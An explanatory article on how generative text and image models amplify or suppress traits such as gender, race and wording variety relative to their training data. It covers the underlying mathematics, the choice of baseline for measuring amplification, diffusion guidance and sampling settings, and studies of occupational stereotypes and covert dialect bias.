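# How large generative models amplify or suppress traits in their training data

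## How a model's outputs can differ from its training data

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images after training on a very large collection of existing ones. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on generative models of language, and programs such as Stable Diffusion generate images from written descriptions. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the training examples well, so people often describe these models as imitators or mirrors of their data.

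Researchers often find that a feature appears at different rates in a model's outputs and in its training data. Such countable features, called traits here, include the gender of a pictured nurse, a favourite word, the format of an answer and a political opinion. Amplification means that a trait is more frequent, or an imbalance larger, in the outputs than in a baseline; suppression means the reverse. The baseline can be the training data, but researchers also compare outputs with real-world statistics, people's answers or an even split.

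Amplification is odd because training fits a model to its data as closely as possible, which should lead the model to repeat an imbalance in the data rather than exaggerate it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) describe this puzzle in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*.

### Why pretraining should reproduce the data's rates

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model processes a huge body of text. The penalty for each token in that text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it.

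Suppose a certain sentence in the training data continues with "he" 70% of the time and with "she" 30% of the time. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible. The average is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.76 at 0.9, where each "she" adds a large penalty. Exaggerating the majority therefore makes the model a worse predictor, and training should correct it.

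Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They study whether models are calibrated, meaning that across all the questions where a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, that answer is right about 70% of the time. If it is right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its penalty by moving some probability away from its favourite answers, and they argue that pretraining usually makes such easy improvements. They prove one step of this argument and support the others with weaker theorems and with experiments on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Base models that first reasoned at length were not reliably calibrated, and neither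 were models with instruction training.

Calibration is an average over many questions, so a calibrated model can still produce the wrong rate for one trait after one prompt. Calibration also concerns how often a trait follows a given context, which can differ from its overall rate in the data. For example, a prompt that mentions only "an engineer" resembles some picture captions more than others, and the share of women in the pictures with those captions may be far from the share among all pictured engineers. Seshadri and colleagues trace much of the amplification they first measured in Stable Diffusion to such mismatches. The calibration result is still a reason to look closely at what happens after pretraining.

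### The stages at which a rate can change

Some of the change happens before training starts, when builders decide which web pages, books and code to include and in what proportions. The resulting data differ from both the web and the world. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a common order of training stages: pretraining, a shorter "midtraining" on a different mixture, an extension to longer texts, then supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The last three stages make up post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

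The training stages differ greatly in size. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives figures for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers. Pretraining used 6 trillion tokens and midtraining used 100 billion. Supervised fine-tuning then used about 2.3 million example answers, preference training about 200,000 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning about 105,000 prompts.

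Supervised fine-tuning is further training on chosen example answers. It works much like pretraining, except that the model now learns to match the rates in the examples. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the examples for this version of Olmo 3, so their habits became the new target. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that data used later in training have a larger influence on a model's behaviour, so a few million examples can matter even after trillions of tokens.

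Preference training, often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model judged one better. Any trait that is more common among the preferred answers than the rejected ones can spread, whether or not the judges cared about it. Such a difference can arise, for example, because human raters tend to like familiar text (typicality bias). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scored ones more likely. The model no longer has to match how often traits appear in a collection of text.

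Two further steps after training can affect the outputs without changing the model. A sampling procedure uses the model's probabilities to choose words, and the company that runs the model can add hidden instructions to a user's prompt. Biderman and colleagues recall that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", and that OpenAI responded by secretly appending words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied but the model's associations stayed the same, so anyone who judged the model only by counting pictures would have been wrong about it.

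### Sampling temperature

The main sampling control is the temperature, written τ below. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_τ(i) = p(i)^(1/τ) / Σ_j p(j)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the outputs follow the model's own rates. For the same invented 70/30 split, setting τ to 0.5 makes the exponent 2, so the probabilities become 0.49 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives about 84% and 16%. A model that matched its data perfectly would therefore amplify the majority at this setting. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the more common word approaches 100%.

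Lower temperatures are common. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, which would turn a 70/30 split into about 80/20. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, but they wanted the same setting for every model they compared. They also used "top-p" sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95% and discards the rest. If one word has a 97% chance and another has 3%, the second never appears.

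Temperature acts on each token separately, so its effect on a trait can be calculated exactly only when a single token determines that trait. The effect is harder to calculate for a trait that emerges over a whole paragraph, such as tone or plot.

### Rewards, and a penalty for leaving the base model

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities themselves. If the only aim is the highest average reward, the best policy is to give the top-scoring answer every time. In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers although many others would be acceptable. Researchers had usually blamed too little exploration during training, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the aim of maximising average reward.

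Many builders therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities p lie from the old ones and β sets the weight of the penalty. In practice p_base is often a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. To find the best p, set the derivative to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to one. This gives log p(y) = log p_base(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, or

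p(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

for an answer y with reward r(y). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines and describes the result as the base model's distribution, exponentially tilted by the reward.

Because the effect of reward is exponential, a small difference in reward can greatly amplify a majority trait or make a minority trait dominant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, that the more common answer receives 0.2 more reward, and that β is 0.1. The reward multiplies the initial odds of 1.5 to 1 by e², about 7.4, which makes them roughly 11 to 1 and the split about 92/8. If the less common answer had received the extra 0.2 instead, the split would have been about 17/83.

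A weaker penalty strengthens the effect. With β at 0.01, the same gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the smaller OLMo 2 model, set β to 0.01 in its reinforcement learning runs, and Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no such penalty. The formula is only a rough guide to either case, because the OLMo 2 runs rescaled rewards within each group of answers and no real run continues until it reaches the ideal solution.

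The formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. For example, a base model might solve a mathematics problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and get it wrong the other 50%. If training rewards only correctness and continues until the wrong answers vanish, the model will use method A 60% of the time and method B 40%. Both shares double, so the ratio between them stays at 3 to 2.

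In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from these two properties that, under common settings, even perfectly optimizing the objective reduces variety. If a good answer was a thousand times rarer than another in the base model, it stays a thousand times rarer after training. Adjusting β cannot change that ratio, so GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the base model seldom gives.

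### A formula for amplification

For a trait with two values, such as men and women in pictures, a common measure compares two distances from an even split:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is one group's percentage in the outputs, and T is its percentage in the training data. A positive result means amplification, and a negative one means suppression. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea, and Seshadri and colleagues adapted it to this form.

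Zhao and colleagues studied programs that label pictures rather than generate them. In one training set, men were 33% of the people shown cooking. When the trained program labelled new pictures, it identified the cook as a man in only 16% of the cooking scenes. The formula gives |16 − 50| − |33 − 50| = 34 − 17, an amplification of 17 points. A labelling program must give one answer per picture, and if it is trained only for accuracy, the safest answer in a doubtful case is the more common label. The effect resembles sampling at a temperature near zero.

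The formula doesn't show when an imbalance reverses. If women make up 30% of the training pictures and 70% of the outputs, A is zero, even though women have gone from the minority to the majority. Seshadri and colleagues left occupations with such reversals out of their averages for this reason.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found a deeper problem with the 2017 measure when they reran its analysis on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which about 71% of the people are men. The measure classed ovens as a male object because men appeared in more than half (56%) of the pictures with an oven. But 56% is lower than men's share of the whole collection, so ovens were in fact associated with women. The trained model strengthened that association, and the measure recorded the change as a reduction in bias.

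The share of men among keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the program's labels. The program could have predicted "keyboard" because a picture showed a man, or "man" because it showed a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky used a directional measure, which reports the two effects separately, and found the second effect, with keyboards leading the program to predict "man". The program also labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving its cut-off between "man" and "woman" so that the two rates agreed lowered the average amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, which suggests that much of the original finding came from where the cut-off was set.

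Later work has continued to revise these measures. *DPA* (2024) shows that the 2021 measure stays at zero whenever the training data are balanced, no matter how skewed the predictions are, and offers a replacement. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends directional measurement to written captions. Measurement is somewhat simpler for an image generator, because the prompt fixes the occupation and only the person's gender can vary. The simple formula is adequate there, as long as the reader knows what T stands for.

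### How the baseline can reverse the verdict

T need not come from the training data. Among the training pictures that Seshadri and colleagues sampled for the word "manager", 13.0% showed women. Stable Diffusion 1.4, given the prompt "A photo of the face of a manager", produced women 20.6% of the time. Compared with its training data, the generator reduced the imbalance:

|20.6 − 50| − |13.0 − 50| = 29.4 − 37.0 = −7.6

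The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 20.9 million people in management occupations in 2025, of whom 8.7 million, or 41.8%, were women. With that figure as the baseline, the same pictures show a large amplification:

|20.6 − 50| − |41.8 − 50| = 29.4 − 8.2 = +21.2

The government's category is broader than the everyday word "manager" and covers only one country, while the captions came from English-language pages anywhere on the web. A better-matched statistic would change the 21.2 figure, but not its sign unless women's real share were below 20.6%.

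Both results are correct, but they serve different purposes. A builder who wants to know what training did to the data needs the first, and someone worried about the impression the pictures give of working life needs the second. Someone who thinks a prompt that doesn't specify gender should produce men and women equally will compare the pictures with an even split, from which they differ by 29.4 points. Saying only that a model "amplifies bias" leaves it unclear which comparison is meant.

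### Measuring variety

Many traits don't divide naturally into two values. For example, nobody can list in advance all the stories a chatbot might tell, so researchers collect many answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ from one another.

The simplest way to measure diversity is to count word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n words, and n-gram diversity is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. If a set of answers contains 1,000 three-word runs and 400 of them are distinct, the score is 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues instead divide the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws, which makes texts of different lengths easier to compare. Both scores measure only wording, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as varied even though they give the same answer.

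To compare meanings, researchers use a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for each text so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. The average distance between all pairs of answers then measures variety. It is near 0 when every answer means the same and near 1 when the answers have little in common. This measure becomes less sensitive as variety increases. The average distance is 0.5 when answers are split equally between two wholly different meanings, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight.

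Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a solution from ecology, where biologists express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. Their method starts with a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers and arranges these in an n-by-n table K. It then computes the eigenvalues λ of K/n, which are never negative and add up to one, and so can play the part that species' shares play in ecology. The score is

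VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Sixteen answers score between 1, if they are all identical, and 16, if they are all completely different. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. Rare answers count for less than common ones. For example, a sample of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, which have nothing in common, scores about 1.4, while an even mixture would score 2. Doubling the number of equally common, unrelated answers doubles the score, so a fall from 4 to 2 means the effective variety has halved.

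The score depends on the choice of similarity function, so two researchers using different embeddings can get different numbers from the same texts. It needs no training data for comparison, which makes it easy to apply to models whose data are secret. But it does not distinguish useful variety from errors or nonsense, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

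## Gender in generated pictures of people at work

Image generators became widely available in 2022, and researchers soon found that the people in their pictures fitted occupational stereotypes more closely than real workers do. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and generated 100 pictures for each. They used CLIP, a model that can turn images into lists of numbers, to check whether each face was closer to an average of photographs of women or of men. Every picture of a nurse, a housekeeper or a flight attendant was labelled as a woman. Using the same method for race, they labelled 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States who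 are white.

The distortions also followed pay and prestige. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. In US statistics, chefs are less likely than cooks to be white, but most of the generated chefs were white and most of the generated cooks were non-white.

Journalists at Bloomberg analyzed more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion pictures in 2023. Women appeared in about 3% of the pictures of judges, although 34% of American judges were women.

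Both analyses used real-world statistics as the baseline and did not measure the training data, so they could not show whether the model had amplified a skew in that data or copied it.

### Comparing Stable Diffusion with its training data

The early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. LAION was public at the time, so Seshadri and colleagues could compare the training pictures with the generated ones. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions contained the occupation's name. They then generated 500 pictures per occupation with each of four prompts: "A photo of the face of a [occupation]", "A portrait photo of a [occupation]", "A photo of a [occupation] smiling" and "A photo of a [occupation] at work". They did this with both version 1.4 and version 1.5 of the model, for a total of 248,000 generated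 pictures.

CLIP labelled the people as men or women. Seshadri and colleagues kept only pictures with a single face and a confident label. Seven people checked 200 of the pictures, and the majority agreed with CLIP on 98% of them.

On average, the gender split in the pictures from version 1.4 was 12.57 percentage points further from even than in the training pictures. Women were 88.8% of the nurses in the training sample and 100% of the generated nurses. They were 23.0% of the programmers in the training sample, but at most 0.2% of the programmers generated from any prompt.

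Part of this gap arises because people tend to mention a person's gender in captions when it is unusual for the job. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the person's gender, with a word like "female", a pronoun or a first name, compared with 30% of the captions for men. The prompts never stated a gender, so a fairer baseline includes only captions that don't state one either.

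Women were 17.6% of all the sampled mechanics. Keeping only the captions that don't mention gender, which removes 68% of the women and 30% of the men, lowers that share to an estimated 9%. When the prompt asked for a mechanic's face, 1.6% of the generated pictures showed women. The apparent amplification is therefore 16 percentage points against all the captions, but only about 7 against those that don't mention gender.

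Across the 62 occupations, 59.5% of the captions stated a gender. Leaving them out lowered the average amplification from 12.57 to 8.66 points.

The same word can also refer to different kinds of people in captions and prompts. In LAION, "president" often means the head of a company, a charity or a sports club. When the prompt specified only "a president", the model usually generated a national leader, often an American one. Seshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, which they found by comparing sentence embeddings. For "president", most of these captions described heads of state. This change alone reduced the amplification to 6.76 points, and also removing gendered captions reduced it to 4.35.

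| Training captions in the baseline | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| The same, without captions that state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest in meaning to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions, without those that state gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

In a last test, they changed the prompts instead of the baseline. When they gave version 1.4 the original random captions as prompts, so that the two sets of texts were identical, amplification fell to 0.68 points. However, more than half of those captions stated a gender, and the model followed it 98.41% of the time, which left almost no room for amplification. The captions that didn't state a gender are more informative, and amplification for them was 2.05 points.

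The model might have done well on this test by reproducing pictures it had memorised with their captions. To check, Seshadri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the captions. Amplification hardly changed, at 0.69 points for all the paraphrases and 2.49 points for those that didn't state a gender.

Some amplification remains after both corrections to the baseline, and how much depends on the prompt. Average amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Small changes in wording could also reverse which gender was in the majority. For example, women were 9.4% of the attorneys in portrait photos and 65.1% of the attorneys "at work". Some of the remaining amplification may come from CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts. CLIP's training data are secret, so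 outsiders can't check what it contributed.

These averages leave out the occupations whose majority gender reversed, which include some of the largest changes. Women were 30.2% of the surgeons in the training sample but 82.5% of the generated surgeons with two of the four prompts. Supervisors changed in the opposite direction, from 65.2% women to between 4.8% and 18.3%. Nine occupations reversed with every prompt in version 1.4, and Seshadri and colleagues have no explanation for this.

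Seshadri and colleagues conclude in their conference poster that models "match the training data distribution quite well". This is accurate for the test with captions as prompts, but less true of the short prompts that people usually type. Someone who types "a programmer" will still get almost nothing but men. The finding matters more to model builders than to users, because builders can change the training captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting them to resemble real prompts.

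### How guidance changes the rates

Captions cannot be the whole explanation, because settings that builders and users choose after training also change the result. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. At every step, the model makes two estimates of how the picture should change, one with the prompt and one without it. The guidance scale, w below, exaggerates the difference between them:

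guided estimate = s(x, prompt) + w · [s(x, prompt) − s(x, no prompt)]

Here x is the unfinished picture, and s is the direction in which its probability rises fastest. At w = 0 the sampler follows the model's estimate for the prompt. Higher values give sharper pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less. Many programs add 1 to w, so the usual Stable Diffusion setting of 7.5 corresponds to w = 6.5.

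The formula suggests why guidance can amplify a trait. In mathematical terms, s is the gradient of a log-probability. By Bayes' rule, the difference in the brackets is the gradient of log p(prompt | x), which measures how strongly a picture suggests the prompt. Guidance therefore pushes the sampler towards pictures in proportion to

p(x | prompt) · p(prompt | x)^w

although real samplers reach this distribution only approximately. If a trait helps to identify the prompt, pictures with that trait gain from the second factor.

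Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of two handwritten digits, that 90% of the zeros have a red background and 90% of the ones a green background, and that a model recognises the digits only by colour. The model then gives a red picture a 0.9 probability of being a zero and a green picture a 0.1 probability. Guidance at w = 1 multiplies each colour's share of the zeros by that probability, which gives red zeros a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and green zeros 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so nearly 99% of the generated zeros will be red. If the model recognised the digits perfectly by shape, colour would add no information and guidance would leave the share at 90%. Gender could have the same effect as colour if the model treats being a woman as partial evidence of being a nurse.

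In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested guidance on almost exactly this kind of data. They trained diffusion models on coloured digits, and knew the baseline exactly because they had planted the link between digit and colour themselves. They also used a set of faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. For each model, they measured the share of "bias-aligned" pictures, those that follow the planted pattern.

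The same model could suppress or amplify the pattern without retraining, depending on the sampling settings. The bias-aligned share was lower than in the training data with weak guidance and few denoising steps, and higher with strong guidance.

### Why more steps can mean more men

The number of steps also mattered when Roos and colleagues varied it separately. In one set of ten digits, 90% of the pictures had the planted colour. The share among the pictures the model generated was below 90% with few steps and above 90% with many.

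Roos and colleagues found a similar trend in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They used between 6 and 250 steps, and men's share of the pictures ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. Women's share therefore fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, or by about three quarters. They did not measure the share of women in comparable LAION captions, so it is unknown whether any of these settings amplified or suppressed the data's imbalance. The result does show that a share measured at one setting may not hold at another.

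The proposed explanation has two parts. First, a sampler with few steps makes early numerical errors that push the unfinished picture away from the paths the model has learned. Later steps correct the errors, but by then the picture may be heading for a rarer result, such as a woman lawyer. Second, some samplers add fresh noise along the way, which can move a picture from one path to another. Most paths lead to the common result, so a picture is more likely to move onto one of those than off one, and each additional noisy step gives it another chance to do so.

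The digit experiments support the part about noise. Adding more noise raised the bias-aligned share, and the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added noise. Noise at the very beginning or the very end made almost no difference, which suggests that the model sets the background colour somewhere in between. But the lawyers' share changed even with a sampler that added no fresh noise, so numerical error is the more likely cause there. Roos and colleagues present the whole account as a hypothesis, and part of it contradicts their expectation that any departure from a fixed path would produce more rare pictures.

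Roos and colleagues also used a program that predicts how much people will like a picture. Its scores for the pictures of lawyers stopped rising after a fairly small number of steps, while the share of men kept growing. A developer could therefore stop earlier and get somewhat more pictures of women with little loss of quality, although at least 94.9% of the pictures would still show men.

In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models that generate pictures without prompts or guidance. One of their data sets was CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 traits. They generated 10,000 faces and used the same classifier to label these and a set of real photographs. For clear-cut traits, such as gender and eyeglasses, the rates in the two sets differed by an average of only 0.71 points.

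The average shift was 3.25 points for traits that are a matter of degree, such as a big nose or looking young. Many faces are close to the classifier's dividing line for such traits, so a slight change in the faces moves many across it. Zhang and colleagues also found smaller shifts in their large diffusion model than in their small one.

They reported only the size of each shift, not its direction, so their averages do not show whether majorities grew. CelebA's images are also much less varied than the web's. Even so, a gender shift of around one point is far smaller than the 12.57 points that Seshadri and colleagues first measured. Together, the two studies suggest that diffusion models learn the gender balance of their data fairly accurately, and that most of the amplification comes from short prompts and guidance.

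### How builders tried to correct the pictures

Nobody yet knows how to choose training data that will produce a target rate, so builders have often changed the prompts instead. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that DALL-E 2 would produce more diverse people when a prompt didn't specify race or gender, but it didn't explain how. Users worked out the method by asking for a person holding a sign without saying what was on it. Some of the signs read "black" or "female", because the system had added those words to the end of the prompt. Biderman and colleagues criticise hidden additions like these.

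The change clearly affected the trait it targeted. When Bianchi and colleagues prompted DALL-E with occupations, the pictures showed both men and women, with a range of skin tones. Other stereotypes remained, since a short list of added words can correct only the traits it covers. Prompts for "a happy couple" still produced only pictures of a man and a woman. When they asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the woman with a visible disability appeared to be listening to someone else, which did not happen when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde".

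A more public failure came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot answered requests for German soldiers of 1943 with pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also generated popes and American founding fathers of races and genders that none of the real ones had. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, said Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

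Gemini suppressed an imbalance that the request called for. A prompt for "a doctor" leaves gender and race open, and a developer can reasonably decide to vary them, but a prompt for "a pope of the Middle Ages" implies a man. A correction that ignores this difference will produce historical errors when it works as designed.

Users can ask for diversity in their prompts, but the results are hard to predict. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators, including DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4, on pictures of CEOs, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. When the prompts encouraged diversity, some generators produced a real mixture of people, some barely changed, and others, in the paper's words, "overcorrect into unrealistic uniformity".

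### Measurements of newer generators

Most generators tested since 2025 still show too many men compared with labour statistics, but generators differ greatly. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial generators in July and August 2025. It used 75 prompts, split equally among jobs that mostly men do, jobs that mostly women do, and jobs not strongly associated with either gender. The table gives men's share of the workers and of the pictures.

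| | Mostly male jobs | Jobs without a strong association | Mostly female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81.1% | 49.8% | 17.0% |
| All 13 generators | 93.0% | 68.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 88% | 16% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96% | 44% | 16% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 40% | 4% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 44% | 37.5% |

The generators amplified the imbalance in male jobs by about 12 points. Contreras writes that they also amplified it in female jobs, but his percentages show a slight decrease that was not statistically significant. Men were 17.0% of the workers in those jobs and 22.5% of the pictures. A general tendency to produce men would explain all three columns better than an exaggeration of every stereotype.

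Not every generator showed that tendency. Men appeared in 52% of Imagen 4's pictures overall, but it sorted men and women into male and female jobs more strictly than the real workforce does. Nova Canvas was the only generator with no significant difference between the two kinds of job. Contreras thinks the most likely reason is that Amazon rewrites prompts or filters the results, but he could not check. His figures for single generators are rough because each one produced only one picture per prompt, or about 25 per column. He also works for the company that makes the automated test.

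*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gives firmer support for the pattern in male-majority jobs. It covers 365 occupations with US statistics, and the generators almost always exaggerated the male majority where there was one. In occupations with a female majority, Flux models exaggerated the imbalance more often than they reduced it, while Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it.

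At least one recent image generator greatly overrepresents women in some jobs. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated 15,000 portraits of hospital staff with six models that anyone can download, and labelled every picture by hand. All six models depicted every nurse as a woman, and three (HunyuanImage 2.1, HiDream-I1-dev and Qwen-Image) depicted every surgeon as a man. But in the pictures from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev, women made up 77% of surgeons, compared with about 22% in the United States, as well as 83% of hospital directors and 91% of paramedics.

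These averages combine five versions of the prompt, and the wording made a large difference. FLUX.1-dev produced men in 67% of its "corporate" portraits of surgeons but in only 5% of its "beautiful" ones. Qwen-Image produced men in both cases. FLUX1.1 [pro], from the same company as FLUX.1-dev, did not show the tilt towards women in Contreras's test. It produced only men for the male jobs and 80% men for the jobs without a strong association.

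Stable Diffusion 1.4, which predates these models, also overrepresented women among surgeons, producing 82.5% women with some prompts. Deliberate correction by developers is therefore only one possible explanation, and Vandewiele and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

### Disagreements between measurements

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using 8,000 pictures. Men's share was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in version 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Compared with the US workforce, the four models under-represented women by an average of 20 to 31 points. Among the more balanced jobs, scientists had one of the widest gaps. Women make up 48% of scientists in the US statistics but appeared in only 1% to 18% of the pictures.

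Some of these figures conflict with earlier ones. Gupta and Brown report that version 1.5 showed most teachers as men. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same version and found women in 58.2% to 87.4% of the pictures of teachers, depending on the prompt. The labelling program is a likelier cause than the prompts, which differed a little but in both studies included one for a teacher "at work". Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which was trained mainly on real photographs, and one person checked its labels on 50 pictures. If DeepFace often mistakes generated women for men, the true gaps are smaller than they reported. Their comparison between versions could still be right, as long as the program makes similar errors on all four.

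Two studies of DALL-E 3 also found opposite biases. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) uses Finnish job statistics as its baseline and reports that fewer than half of DALL-E 3's pictures showed women even in occupations where women hold over 90% of the jobs. In occupations with a balanced workforce, 3.2% of the pictures showed women. Pictures from Ideogram, another commercial generator, were close to the Finnish figures. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), however, covers 30 professions with 50 pictures each and reports that DALL-E 3 consistently favoured women in one group of those professions.

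Different jobs and prompts could explain this conflict. So could hidden instructions, because the company that runs a generator can change how it rewrites users' prompts from month to month. Vandewiele and colleagues excluded DALL-E 3 from their study for that reason and tested only models they could run on their own computers.

How a prompt describes a job also affects how often the picture shows a man. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports on 134 pictures that Midjourney produced for 67 occupations from prompts that didn't state a gender. Overall, 73.9% of the pictures showed a man. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described what the person does.

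### Age, race and looks

When a prompt doesn't specify a person's traits, an image generator has to fill in more than gender. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that every model it covers produced too many people under 40, and that most produced too many people who looked white. Some Chinese models produced too many white-looking people even when the prompt was in Chinese. The opposite racial skew, which embarrassed Google in 2024, was therefore not typical of the models covered.

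Generators also make people better-looking. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 generators prompts that named a sex, a racial or national group and in some cases an occupation, but never mentioned appearance. American adults then rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10. The 23 generators with enough rated pictures all scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. One possible reason they list is training on people's preferences, which rewards pictures users like to look at.

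Here too, the result depended on whether people or programs rated the faces. When programs did, the gap in attractiveness between generated and real people nearly halved from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 to GPT Image 2 and also shrank across three versions of Midjourney. In human ratings, the gap fell only slightly for OpenAI, from 2.06 to 1.81 points, and grew for Midjourney, from 0.97 to 1.62. The programs' scores agreed only moderately with people's, so Alvero and colleagues relied on the human ratings to judge attractiveness.

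## Racial and other social bias as language models grew

An image generator asked for a nurse has to depict someone, so researchers can measure its stereotypes by counting the kinds of people in its pictures. Stereotypes in a language model can be harder to find. A chatbot may answer a direct question about race even-handedly, yet recommend different jobs to people of different races. Researchers call a prejudice overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names the group, and covert when the prompt only hints at the group.

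### The dialect experiment

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect to hint at a speaker's race. African American English has its own grammatical rules. For example, a speaker may say "I be so happy" about something that happens regularly, where Standardized American English has "I am so happy". Sociolinguists have long played listeners the same content in two dialects and asked them what the speakers are like. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to written prompts that never mentioned race.

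They started with 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standardized American English. They put every text into prompts such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that a model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. The score of an adjective x is an average over the n pairs of texts:

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | African American text) / P(x | Standardized text)]

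A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with speakers of African American English. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after every African American text and 1% after every translation, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69. A second set of tweets, in which the two dialects had different content, gave similar results.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five adjectives people chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. People in those years also chose some positive words, such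 as "musical" and "religious", but the models' strongest associations were all negative.

The top adjectives from the newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were all negative when the prompt contained only the dialect, but all positive, including "brilliant", when it mentioned Black people directly.

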